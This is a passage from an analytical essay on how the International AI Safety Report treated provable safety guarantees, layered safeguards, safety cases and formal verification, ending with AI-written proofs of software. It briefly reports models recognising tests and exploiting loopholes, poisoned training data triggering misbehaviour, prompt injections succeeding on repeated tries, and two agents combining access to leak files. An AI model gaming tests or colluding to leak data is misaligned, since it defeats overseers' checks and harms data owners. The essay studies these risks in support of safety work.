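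Even then, the share of attacks that succeed can rise far above 5% once somebody finds an attack that defeats every layer and posts it online, because real attackers copy what works.

Some of the interim report's evidence suggests that the layers' weaknesses are likely to overlap. Chatbots were more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data, and a filter based on a similar model could easily have the same weakness. Adversarial training sometimes made language models less robust to attacks not included in the training, so strengthening a layer against some attacks may weaken it against others. The report also warns that banks relying on the same AI model may make similar choices and become vulnerable together, but it doesn't extend that warning to safeguards that rely on the same model.

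The problem of safety layers failing together is much older than AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which recommends defence in depth, describes an accident in which an aircraft broke up and a bomb with four safety mechanisms fell. The break-up made two of the mechanisms ineffective, and the fall disengaged a third. The accident supports using layers, since one mechanism remained, but it also shows the danger of multiplying failure rates. If each mechanism had one chance in 100 of failing and the failures were independent, three particular mechanisms would fail together once in a million cases, but here a single accident defeated three.

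The assumption that layers fail independently matters more as layers are added. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives an example in which every technique has a 0.1 probability of failing and harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the failures are independent, the combined probability is one in 10 billion, which corresponds to ten techniques. If the ten always failed in the same cases, it would be one in ten, a billion times higher, even though each technique is equally reliable in both cases.

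Dalrymple and colleagues state that if two components each fail in at most 1 case in n, both fail together in at most 1 case in n², provided their failures are independent. One of their examples is a car that detects objects with cameras, radar and laser sensors. Independence is fairly plausible there because the sensors work on different physical principles, although heavy rain might affect more than one. Their other example is a group of different AI models that look for malicious inputs. Independence is harder to defend in that case if the models learned from similar data.

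*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a further reason for doubt. It considers software that AI models write, defend and test. If similar models do all three jobs, the one that writes the software can introduce flaws that the others miss. The paper cites a finding that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If the same is true of safety filters and monitors, each extra AI layer may add less protection as models improve. Human reviewers are less likely to share a model's blind spots, but the interim report points out that they are expensive and impractical for a chat service with millions of users.

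A company that relies on layers therefore needs evidence about how the layers' failures are related, and a safety case is a natural place to present it. Section 5.1.2 suggests reviewing safety cases alongside "risk cases", in which outside experts look for what the developer has missed. An obvious thing for them to look for would be attacks that get past every layer at once.

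## The Report from January 2025 to 2026: how the assessment changed

The two full editions of the Report keep the central finding of May 2024 that nobody can yet guarantee that a general-purpose AI system is safe. But each gives the subject less space than the one before, and the 2026 edition discusses a different kind of proof.

Guarantees get less space in each successive executive summary. The May 2024 summary had two passages on them. In January 2025 Bengio's team kept one, in the headline to the part on risk management, which notes that AI has "no quantitative risk estimation or guarantees" like those in other safety-critical fields. The executive summary that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote a year later does not contain the words "guarantee", "proof" or "quantitative".

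| Edition | Where guarantees appear | Verdict on maturity | Alternative it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Executive summary, chapters 3 to 5, conclusion | No quantitative guarantees exist; useful proofs not yet possible | Defence in depth |
| 2025 Report | Executive summary; sections 3.2.1, 3.3, 3.4.1 and 3.4.3 | Provably safe approaches "remain theoretical"; not even approximate guarantees | Finding and fixing failures, defence in depth, safety cases |
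| Second Key Update, November 2025 | "Safe-by-design" as a label for training methods | None in the highlights or the key points on technical methods | Layered safeguards, company safety frameworks |
| 2026 Report | Sections 3.1 and 3.3, including a table of safeguards | Proofs do not scale to large models and see little use; experts disagree about their promise | Layered safeguards, company safety frameworks, societal resilience |

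The table leaves out the First Key Update of October 2025, which dealt with capabilities and risks and left safeguards to the Second.

### January 2025: not even approximate guarantees

Section 3.2.1 of the 2025 Report, on technical challenges, states most bluntly that it is not yet possible to give even approximate safety guarantees. Section 3.4.1, on training, repeats the point for probabilistic guarantees and adds that there is no viable way to rigorously quantify the risk of unforeseen failures in large systems. Section 3.3, on risk assessment, says that existing methods give no "generalisable guarantees" about the likelihood or severity of harm. The Report hedges only about the future, where it says that some approaches "might" provide guarantees.

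The Report retains the interim report's statement that computer scientists cannot promise that "System X will not do Y", alongside a remark that modern systems may be too complex for anyone to make performance guarantees about them. That remark is a conjecture, based on the fact that networks spread information across many neurons, which makes them hard to interpret. This is a serious obstacle to guarantees based on interpreting the network, but it matters less for the design by Dalrymple and colleagues, which does not require anyone to interpret the core AI.

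The interim report had also suggested that a proof of robustness could in theory cover every attack on a model. The 2025 report's discussion of attacks omits this suggestion, and the remedies it mentions are interpretability and quick detection. In one study it cites, a system that had seen a single example of an attack stopped more than 95% of later attacks of the same kind. This helps against repeated attacks, but only after someone has detected the first one.

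The Report expects that guaranteed safe systems would require significant technological advances and perhaps a different architecture. It concludes that regulation of current systems will have to focus on how companies train and develop them. That is reasonable for systems already on sale, since regulators can't demand a proof that nobody knows how to produce. But it leaves open whether governments should fund research on guarantees or later require them for more dangerous systems.

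### The guaranteed safe programme in the 2025 Report

Section 3.4.1 also contains a paragraph of about 300 words on "safe-by-design" approaches, which combine a specification, a world model and a verifier. This version is looser than the one in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The specification may be written in ordinary language, which somebody must translate into formal language before a formal proof is possible. The verifier checks whether the predicted outcomes of "a given candidate action" would be bad, so it works more like Bengio's guardrail than like a certificate that covers everything a system will ever do.

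Checking actions one at a time can leave a surprisingly large total risk. Suppose a controller takes 1,000 actions a day, and the verifier lets an action through if its probability of causing harm is at most one in a million. Over a year that makes 365,000 actions. If every action were right at the limit and the risks were independent, the probability of at least one harmful action would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.000001)^365,000 ≈ 0.31*

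To keep the yearly probability below one in a million, the verifier would need a limit of about one in 365 billion per action. A limit that small would be meaningful only if the world model were extraordinarily accurate.

The Report lists two advantages of the approach besides the interim report's point that mathematical bounds may hold in unfamiliar situations. Conclusions that follow from formal logic and the laws of probability are easier to understand and verify. Developers can also use the approach to build systems that advance science without acting autonomously, which is the idea behind Bengio's Scientist AI.

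The paragraph describes the chair's own research programme sympathetically and does not discuss what happens if the world model is wrong, a problem that Dalrymple and colleagues address at some length. But it still concludes that nobody had demonstrated practically useful, provable guarantees for general-purpose AI. The interim report had called them not yet possible. "Not yet demonstrated" is slightly milder, but the later report gives no result that would explain the change. Its updates since May 2024 in the same section concern attacks and defences that use a model's internal workings, and training methods that make a model's mistakes harder to spot.

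### The privacy guarantee

The Report is more positive about privacy guarantees. It repeats in section 3.4.3 that developers may be able to attain strong privacy guarantees for medical or financial data. The main technique, differential privacy, adds calibrated noise during training so that the model can learn only a limited amount about any one person.

The standard definition shows why a proof is possible here. Take two training datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of models that training might produce. The training procedure is ε-differentially private if:

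*Pr(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(training on D′ gives a model in S)*

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11, so someone who studies the finished model learns very little about whether that person was in the data. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee is weak. The proof is about the training procedure, which engineers wrote and understand, so nobody has to understand the resulting network. The property to be proved, that one person's data makes little difference, is also easy to state precisely.

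The Report says that the noise can make a model significantly less accurate, that such techniques are hard to apply to large models, and that they may not suit general-purpose models trained on text. The guarantee also does not cover information in the public data that developers first train the model on.

The 2026 Report's narrower scope excludes privacy, so the absence of this candidate for a working guarantee is no evidence that the technique failed.

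### February 2026: proofs that a network has a property

In section 3.1 of the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues replace the sentence about System X with the statement that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours or consistently complete tasks correctly. The new wording is broader in one respect, because it also excludes well-supported statistical estimates, which fall short of proof. In this passage, they drop the remark that systems may be too complex for guarantees, and instead write that without such assurances it is harder to set testing standards and to decide who is liable when a system causes harm.

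Section 3.3 deals with proofs directly, in fewer than 70 words. Some researchers construct mathematical proofs that a model will satisfy certain safety conditions. The section lists three problems with these proofs: they assume that the model will be used in the same context in which it was tested, they are untested against many types of adversaries, and they do not scale to large models. It ends by noting significant debate among experts about how promising interpretability and formal verification are.

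The 2025 Report listed as an advantage of mathematical guarantees that they may hold outside the domain of training and testing. This does not contradict the first of those problems, because the two statements are about different kinds of proof. A guarantee based on a world model can cover situations that were absent from training. For example, a proof about a power-grid controller could cover a pattern of demand that has never occurred, if the description of the grid is accurate for that pattern. A proof about a network alone covers only a stated set of inputs. The 2026 Report moves from the more ambitious kind of proof to the more modest one, and section 3.3 no longer mentions a world model.

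A proof whose assumptions hold already covers every attack within its stated range, so "untested" against many adversaries is an odd way to put the complaint. The difficulty is how much the proof covers, and more testing could reveal the gaps but would not close them.

The scale problem is simpler, and it is the biggest of the three obstacles to getting a proof about a frontier model soon.

A table in the same section summarises 17 kinds of technical safeguard. Formal verification shares a row with interpretability, called "interpretability and safety verification tools". According to the entry, these tools allow higher-confidence assurances but rely on assumptions and are rarely competitive in practice. It is hard to tell how much of this is about proofs. A single rating for both is not very informative, because interpreting a network gives usually partial and sometimes misleading evidence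 about how it works, while a valid proof settles a precisely stated question.

The Report also states that formal verification has seen little use in production systems, while developers of leading models use adversarial training almost universally. This is good evidence about current practice but weaker evidence about what proofs could achieve, because companies under competitive pressure can be expected to adopt cheap methods that work with the models they already have.

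The 2025 and 2026 verdicts concern different things. In 2025, "remain theoretical" described whole systems that are provably safe. The 2026 verdict concerns proofs of particular properties, which researchers had produced for small networks well before 2025. It seems more favourable because a method that does not scale at least exists, but both verdicts can be true even if there was no progress between them. The 2026 glossary does not clarify the difference, because it has no entry for "guarantee", "formal verification", "proof" or "safe by design", although it defines "safety case" and "defence-in-depth".

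### The drift of "safe by design"

The phrase "safe by design" became vaguer over the same period. The 2025 Report keeps the interim report's two senses, systems with quantitative guarantees and products designed around the user's safety. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) later describes its first layer of defence as training with human feedback "or other safe-by-design methods".

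In training with human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. This gives no guarantee. The same update describes human feedback as sometimes inconsistent, flawed or incomplete. In the 2026 Report, the phrase "safe by design" appears without explanation in a diagram caption, as a type of algorithm that spans several stages of development. A policymaker who reads that a company's model is "safe by design" therefore can't tell from these documents whether the company has proved something or followed common practice.

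### Layers take over

The Second Key Update is organised around layered safeguards. Its highlights present defence in depth as the strategy developers are adopting, and it discusses the layers in order, from training to deployment to monitoring.

It also cites developers' own reports, which show that attackers succeed about half the time when they have ten attempts at a prompt injection, an input written to get round a model's safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, and p would be about 6.7%. An attacker would then succeed 75% of the time with twenty attempts and about 97% with fifty. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chances could rise faster, although some targets may resist every attempt. The ten-attempt success rate describes particular attacks on particular models and gives no upper bound on how often attackers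 could succeed with more attempts.

Other figures in the update are also discouraging. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo techniques meant to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues do report that the success rate of prompt injections has been falling. But the evidence supports layering safeguards mainly because each one is weak, and it does not show how much protection they give together.

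The definition of defence in depth also changed. The 2025 Report defines it as layering measures "in cases where no single existing method can provide safety". The 2026 glossary drops that condition and defines it as several layers of independent safeguards. Layering is ordinary good practice, but without the condition, readers can more easily miss that AI developers depend on it so heavily because no single method is adequate.

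Much also depends on the word "independent". The 2026 Report notes in section 3.1 that even separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Like the interim report, however, it does not extend the warning to safeguards.

### Putting a number on risk without a proof

Engineers can estimate a risk numerically without proving a limit on it. In section 3.1, the 2025 Report returns to the comparison with nuclear power, where a public body sets the acceptable risk. The Report notes that numerical risk estimates are not yet typical for general-purpose AI because so much is hard to quantify.

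According to Section 3.3, nobody can predict how people will use a system that has countless uses, so tests of a model can't support reliable quantitative conclusions about risk without strong assumptions about use.

For example, suppose testers find that a model complies with 2% of a certain kind of harmful request. The model gives two harmful answers a day if people make 100 such requests, and 2,000 if they make 100,000. The daily total depends on how many requests people make, which the testers did not measure. A proof about the harm would need the same information for its world model.

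The 2026 Report briefly describes probabilistic risk assessment, the method behind the nuclear figures, in a table of ways to analyse risk. There it notes that researchers have adapted the method for advanced AI, but gives no estimates produced with it. The Report now uses the nuclear comparison to criticise AI companies, whose safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

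Much of the 2026 section on risk management covers these frameworks, in which developers describe how they will handle severe risks as their models become more capable. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most rely on if-then commitments, under which the company will apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain capability. Meta's framework, for instance, rules out release at a "high" level of risk and calls for a halt to development at a "critical" level.

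Some frameworks do contain numbers. xAI sets thresholds using scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities, and the AI developer Magic also sets thresholds using test scores. But these scores measure what a model can do, not the likelihood of harm that a risk threshold limits. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a virology test might be very dangerous or fairly harmless, depending on who can use it and what else they need to make a weapon.

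The frameworks also lack the public control that made the nuclear arrangement attractive. The 2026 Report finds no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. External checks on whether companies follow their frameworks are limited, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept some better than others. The EU, South Korea and California have introduced legal requirements, but according to the Report it is too early to assess their effect on risk.

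### Safety cases move from regulators to companies

The 2025 Report gives a long paragraph to safety cases, which require justified confidence but not a proof. As in aviation or medical devices, the developer would have to show that its product stays within a maximum risk set by a regulator. The Report identifies two weaknesses. The regulator, or another suitable third party, needs enough expertise to judge the argument, and the argument may cover only some of the risks. To address the second, the Report again suggests risk cases by outside experts.

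Their example is a safety case showing that a system is incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power. This argument is attractive because it does not depend on the system's intentions or on any safeguard working, but developers can make it only while the system is weak. During 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons. None of these companies could have confidently argued that its models were incapable of this. They would have had to argue that their safeguards were good enough, which is much harder when skilled attackers keep getting through.

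The companies deserve some credit for adding safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. They treated the doubt as a reason against release without safeguards. But adding safeguards does not show that the remaining risk is low.

The 2026 Report lists safety cases in its table of risk analysis methods and defines them in its glossary, which notes that developers or regulators can use them to decide whether to deploy a system. The emphasis is now on companies. Some frameworks refer to safety cases, and they commonly call for either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after the developer has applied its safeguards. The description no longer includes the regulator's maximum risk.

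Evidence for such a case has meanwhile become harder to gather. A developer without a proof has to rely largely on tests, and the 2026 Report says that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The 2025 Report had cited researchers who argued that testing could not assure the safety of advanced agents that can plan far ahead and tell a test from real use. The argument for some other source of confidence is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was when the Report discussed guarantees at greatest length.

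## Whether a proof could cover the harms that matter

The 2026 Report's criticisms of proofs concern current methods, and better methods might resolve them. Some sceptics argue that no improvement in methods would be enough, because the harms people fear from AI happen in a physical and social world that proofs don't cover.

Andrew Dickson makes this case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) quotes his main points and answers them. Ammann co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and now directs a research programme on these methods at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

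### Proofs are about symbols

A proof derives some statements about symbols from others. To connect a proof to harm, someone has to describe the relevant part of the world in symbols, and any description of a city or a human body is simplified and partly wrong. Dickson therefore argues that a proof can only establish facts about the description.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance lander, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would run correctly. The proof did not guarantee that the craft would land safely on Mars, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the program.

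The objection is older than the current debate. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects earlier versions. One is that proofs can cover algorithms, which are logical structures, but not running programs, which are physical processes. Another is that nobody can link an agent's actions to real outcomes without a complete physical model of the world.

Supporters of verification describe the same gap. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry write that no proof can start without formal descriptions of the system, its environment and the desired property. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark note that the correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, while a robot's designers know its environment only partially. Seshia, Russell and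 Tegmark later co-wrote Dalrymple's paper, so they knew about the problem when they proposed guarantees.

Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't depend on one and allows for probabilities of harm. The reply is right about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, but Dickson's charge is fair against Tegmark, who wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

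### A cautious model can be inexact

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right even though it doesn't give the exact temperature. A proof needs a model that includes everything that could really happen, but the proof is still valid if the model also includes things that couldn't.

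If a water tank's drain removes 12 litres a minute, an engineer can prove that the tank never overflows without knowing the inflow at each moment, as long as they know it never exceeds 12 litres a minute. This also answers much of Dickson's objection that a proof would need complete data about the starting state of the world, because a range of values will often be enough.

However, a cautious model may rule out too much. If the engineer can only say that the inflow is at most 15 litres a minute, the proof fails, even if the tank would never overflow in practice. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing library and supports formal verification as one method among several. In a comment on Ammann's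 reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that cautious models of this kind can be both feasible and informative.

Ammann's evidence on this point is rather limited. One example is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat, but three extra simulated springs modelled it well enough for the robot to beat most human players. That shows a simple model can be useful, but Ammann acknowledges that this one has no certified limit on its error.

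The two sides disagree most concretely about DNA. Dickson holds that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a simulation of the whole human body, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks a proof that a DNA sequence is safe would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes the much smaller task of pairing each protein the virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, and modeling a tiny patch of cell membrane to check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect a human. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is too hard for current technology.

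This reduces the amount of biology required, but the proof still depends heavily on its assumptions. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a valid proof based on a model that included only proteins could clear an influenza virus that infects people. A toxin can also do harm without any virus entering a cell. Biologists already know about both omissions and could easily correct them, so the worrying omissions are the ones nobody has thought of.

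One of two more general replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only in a predictable world, so if AI can become that dangerous, good enough world models must be possible. This does not show that people could build the model a verifier needs, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything the plan might run into.

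They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers testing because it seems to assume less, but it doesn't make the number a proof produces more trustworthy.

### What a doubtful model does to the number

Suppose a verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the probability of some harm is at most one in a million. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, so that the limit may not hold in reality. Write H for the harm and M for the model being right:

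*P(H) = P(H | M) × P(M) + P(H | not M) × P(not M)*

The proof limits P(H | M) to 0.000001. It gives no information about P(H | not M), so a guaranteed limit has to assume the worst, which is 1:

*P(H) ≤ 0.000001 × 0.99 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01000099*

The overall limit is about 1%, or ten thousand times the limit in the proof. Even a proved limit of one in a billion would only lower the overall limit from 1.000099% to 1.0000001%. Halving the doubt about the model would roughly halve the overall limit.

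The true risk may be much lower than 1%. If the chance of harm when the model is wrong were only one in a thousand, the total risk would be about 11 in a million. But the one-in-a-thousand figure would need evidence, and it is hard to defend when an attacker or a capable AI is searching for the model's mistakes.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. In its example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

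Physics provides an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance that such a calculation rests on a mistake is far greater than that, however good the physicists are.

Whether 1% is a reasonable figure for a world model depends on the model. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. That range may not apply to world models. A circuit model that engineers have used daily for decades should do better, and a first attempt to model how millions of people use a chatbot would probably do much worse.

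Ord and colleagues also say that an argument can fail in its background theory, in the model built from that theory, or in the calculation. A machine-checked proof removes almost all doubt about the calculation. This is useful because they consider one mistake per thousand simple calculations a plausible rate. But the proof doesn't reduce doubt about the theory or the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose having the verifier consider several possible models, so that the proof accounts for some of the uncertainty about the model. This helps if one of them is right, but they may all be wrong. As Ord and colleagues note, no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed.

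Engineers can lower the 1% limit in other ways. If the monitor and backup system that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend caught nine out of ten model errors in time, the limit would fall to about 0.1%. Requiring approval under a second model, also with a 1% chance of being wrong, would lower the original limit to about 0.01% if the two models' errors were independent. Both improvements depend on evidence about monitors and models, including evidence of independence, which is doubtful here, as it is for layered safeguards.

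Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but says it would be pointless if anyone really believed there was a guarantee. This is a fair criticism of the word "guarantee", but it is less of a problem for the design, because the monitor checks the assumption that the proof can't check.

By 2026 the proponents described the situation in much the same way. Ammann (2026) writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for the ARIA programme, that as verification grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need to audit these carefully. For example, a regulator could reject a guarantee for a power grid if it assumes two stations can't fail at once.

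An inspector would also need to know that the proof describes the machine being inspected. Dickson doubts that anyone could check every transistor for defects and hidden back doors. In a 2025 reply, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help. The 2026 plan still lists this as an open problem.

### Writing down "harm"

Even a perfect world model would only predict what happens. Someone would still have to specify which outcomes count as harm, and critics doubt that this is possible for a system with open-ended uses.

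Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the person who receives it. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

Their provisional definition of harm compares an outcome with a default and with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a chatbot advises someone to leave a secure job, and a year later the person is poorer but happier. The definition is precise only after somebody assigns a value to each outcome and chooses the default, and people would argue about those choices.

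Ammann answers that designers can avoid defining harm in general by listing states that a particular system must never enter, such as a pressure above a certain level. They can look for gaps in the list by using AI to generate surprising cases that the list permits. Other safety methods also have to deal with the difference between what people want and what they write down, and a formal specification has the advantage that outsiders can read it.

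This works when the designers can specify the bad states. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds suggests trying to specify them for a biology laboratory in a way that blocks unsafe outcomes but not the research of Kevin Esvelt, who studies both gene editing and defences against pandemics. Dangerous and protective research can involve the same organisms and techniques, so it would be hard to write a list of forbidden states that separates them.

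Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock that provably can't be picked. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000, at odds of up to ten to one, that by the end of 2026 nobody would have tried or the attempt would have failed. A lock is a good test of the programme because its purpose is simple, but a designer would still have to decide whether "picking" includes using a magnet, freezing the metal or copying a key from a photograph.

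A newer objection comes from the theory of computation. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. They prove that no algorithm can predict, for every such agent, whether it will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but remains intractable in general.

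A gatekeeper, such as the proof-checking hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, can avoid this result by rejecting anything without a proof. It then doesn't have to decide whether every possible agent is safe, though it will reject some safe ones.

Franco and Gershenson's other result, that agents that are each provably safe can be unsafe together, is more awkward for the proponents. For example, one agent may be able to read confidential files but not connect to the internet, while another can connect but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but they can if they share a folder. The specification therefore has to cover the whole group.

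### A library, a power grid and a chatbot

How serious these objections are depends heavily on the system. Three cases show the range:

| System | Specification | World model | What remains outside the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe software library | Exists and is precise | Exists: the rules of the language and the machine | Faulty hardware; harmful uses of correct code |
| Power-grid controller | Exists for physical limits | Good for the equipment, partial for weather and people | Events outside the assumed ranges |
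| Chatbot that must not help with a bioweapon | None for "help" | None for what users do with the answers | Nearly all of the harm |

For the library, the specification is that the code never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. The world model is small because it only has to describe how the language and the processor behave. Researchers have proved much more about seL4, an operating-system kernel they checked against a full formal specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Memory safety is also a limited property, since a criminal could still use a memory-safe encryption library to lock a hospital's files.

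Ammann calls electrical grids a good fit. The specification can require that the frequency stay within a set band and that no line carry more than its rated load. The physics of the equipment is well understood, and a cautious model can let demand take any value within a range. Suppose the model assumes that at most one power station fails at a time and that the largest supplies 1,000 megawatts. A controller that always keeps 1,200 megawatts of spare capacity available within seconds can then cover any single failure. If a storm disables two large stations at once, the proof no longer applies.

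Dickson warns that guarantees may hold only for short periods, but that could be enough for a grid controller. Ammann describes a design in which a simple, trusted controller backs up the advanced AI. The verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the AI's next couple of steps. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over. The long-term guarantee then depends on the backup and the model of the grid, and engineers can test both against years of operating records.

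The chatbot has neither a specification nor a world model. The same explanation of how to grow a virus may help a vaccine student or a terrorist, and someone can divide a dangerous project into questions that each look innocent. Whether an answer contributes to harm depends on what the person already knows, what equipment they have and what they do next. A specification could ban certain words or sequences, but users could get around the ban by paraphrasing. It could instead require the chatbot to refuse every request, which would make it provably safe but also useless.

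The two sides largely agree on this case. Ammann does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for safety to be specified formally. He also regards it as less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but use the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are important. Comparing the grid with the chatbot supports this complaint.

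Ammann's best response is that many narrow guarantees could add up to substantial protection. Verified software and infrastructure would make it harder for a hostile AI, or a person using one, to do damage, even if nobody could prove anything about the AI's intentions. ARIA has moved in this direction with its 2026 plan, which makes cybersecurity the initial focus for applications and puts more weight on society's resilience, partly because early international agreement on gatekeepers for powerful AI now looks less likely.

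For bioweapons, the corresponding step is to verify the machine that makes the DNA instead of the chatbot. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro says that his proposal with Tegmark never required a proof that a sequence is safe for humans. A biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much more realistic to prove. A verified machine would also stop a customer whose instructions came from a textbook, but it would not address older machines without the check or a dangerous sequence that the board had approved by mistake.

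## Whether proof methods can reach frontier systems

Even a perfect specification is of little use if nobody can prove that a system meets it. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) concludes that current models and methods cannot support strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. The same passage lists other things researchers could verify: AI-written code, the software around a model (scaffolding), and measures to contain the model.

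Proving properties of a frontier model is far harder than proving properties of code, scaffolding or containment measures. Those are programs that engineers can read, while a frontier model is a network of many billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The most important results on software came between September and November, after the 2026 Consensus.

### Proofs about code

Until recently, the main obstacle to verifying software was labour. The usual example is the operating-system kernel seL4. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Few companies could afford that for software that changes every week.

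In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change the economics of proof-writing because the task suits them unusually well. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

The largest test of this idea so far is a project by Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem, described in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

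Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library random data and check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that the project automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that nothing goes wrong on any input up to 64 MB. Testing cannot cover that many inputs. A fuzzer that tries a million inputs a second for ten years would try about 3 × 10^14, but there are 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs of just eight bytes.

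Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof for the Rocq proof checker, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. It also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One bug, in the libexpat library, let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

The guarantees are narrower than "123 verified libraries" suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a particular model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a type that most laptops and servers don't use. The test programs are also single-threaded, while a real application may call the library from several threads at once or use functions that the tests don't call.

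A program that doesn't crash can also still give the wrong answer. An image decoder that always returned a blank picture could pass. In at least one case the project went further, and Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard.

The comparison therefore somewhat undervalues the seL4 proof, which covers a full specification. But the saving in work is still very large. Even at one person-year each, 123 libraries would have taken six times as much work as seL4.

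A proof of much stronger properties followed within three weeks. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's AI agents verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind Signal. Tegmark's team is also working on this app. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is that a conversation becomes secure again after a temporary break-in. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code.

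The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in the language Lean. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specifications. People therefore have to audit about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but at 100 lines an hour this would still take one person 260 hours.

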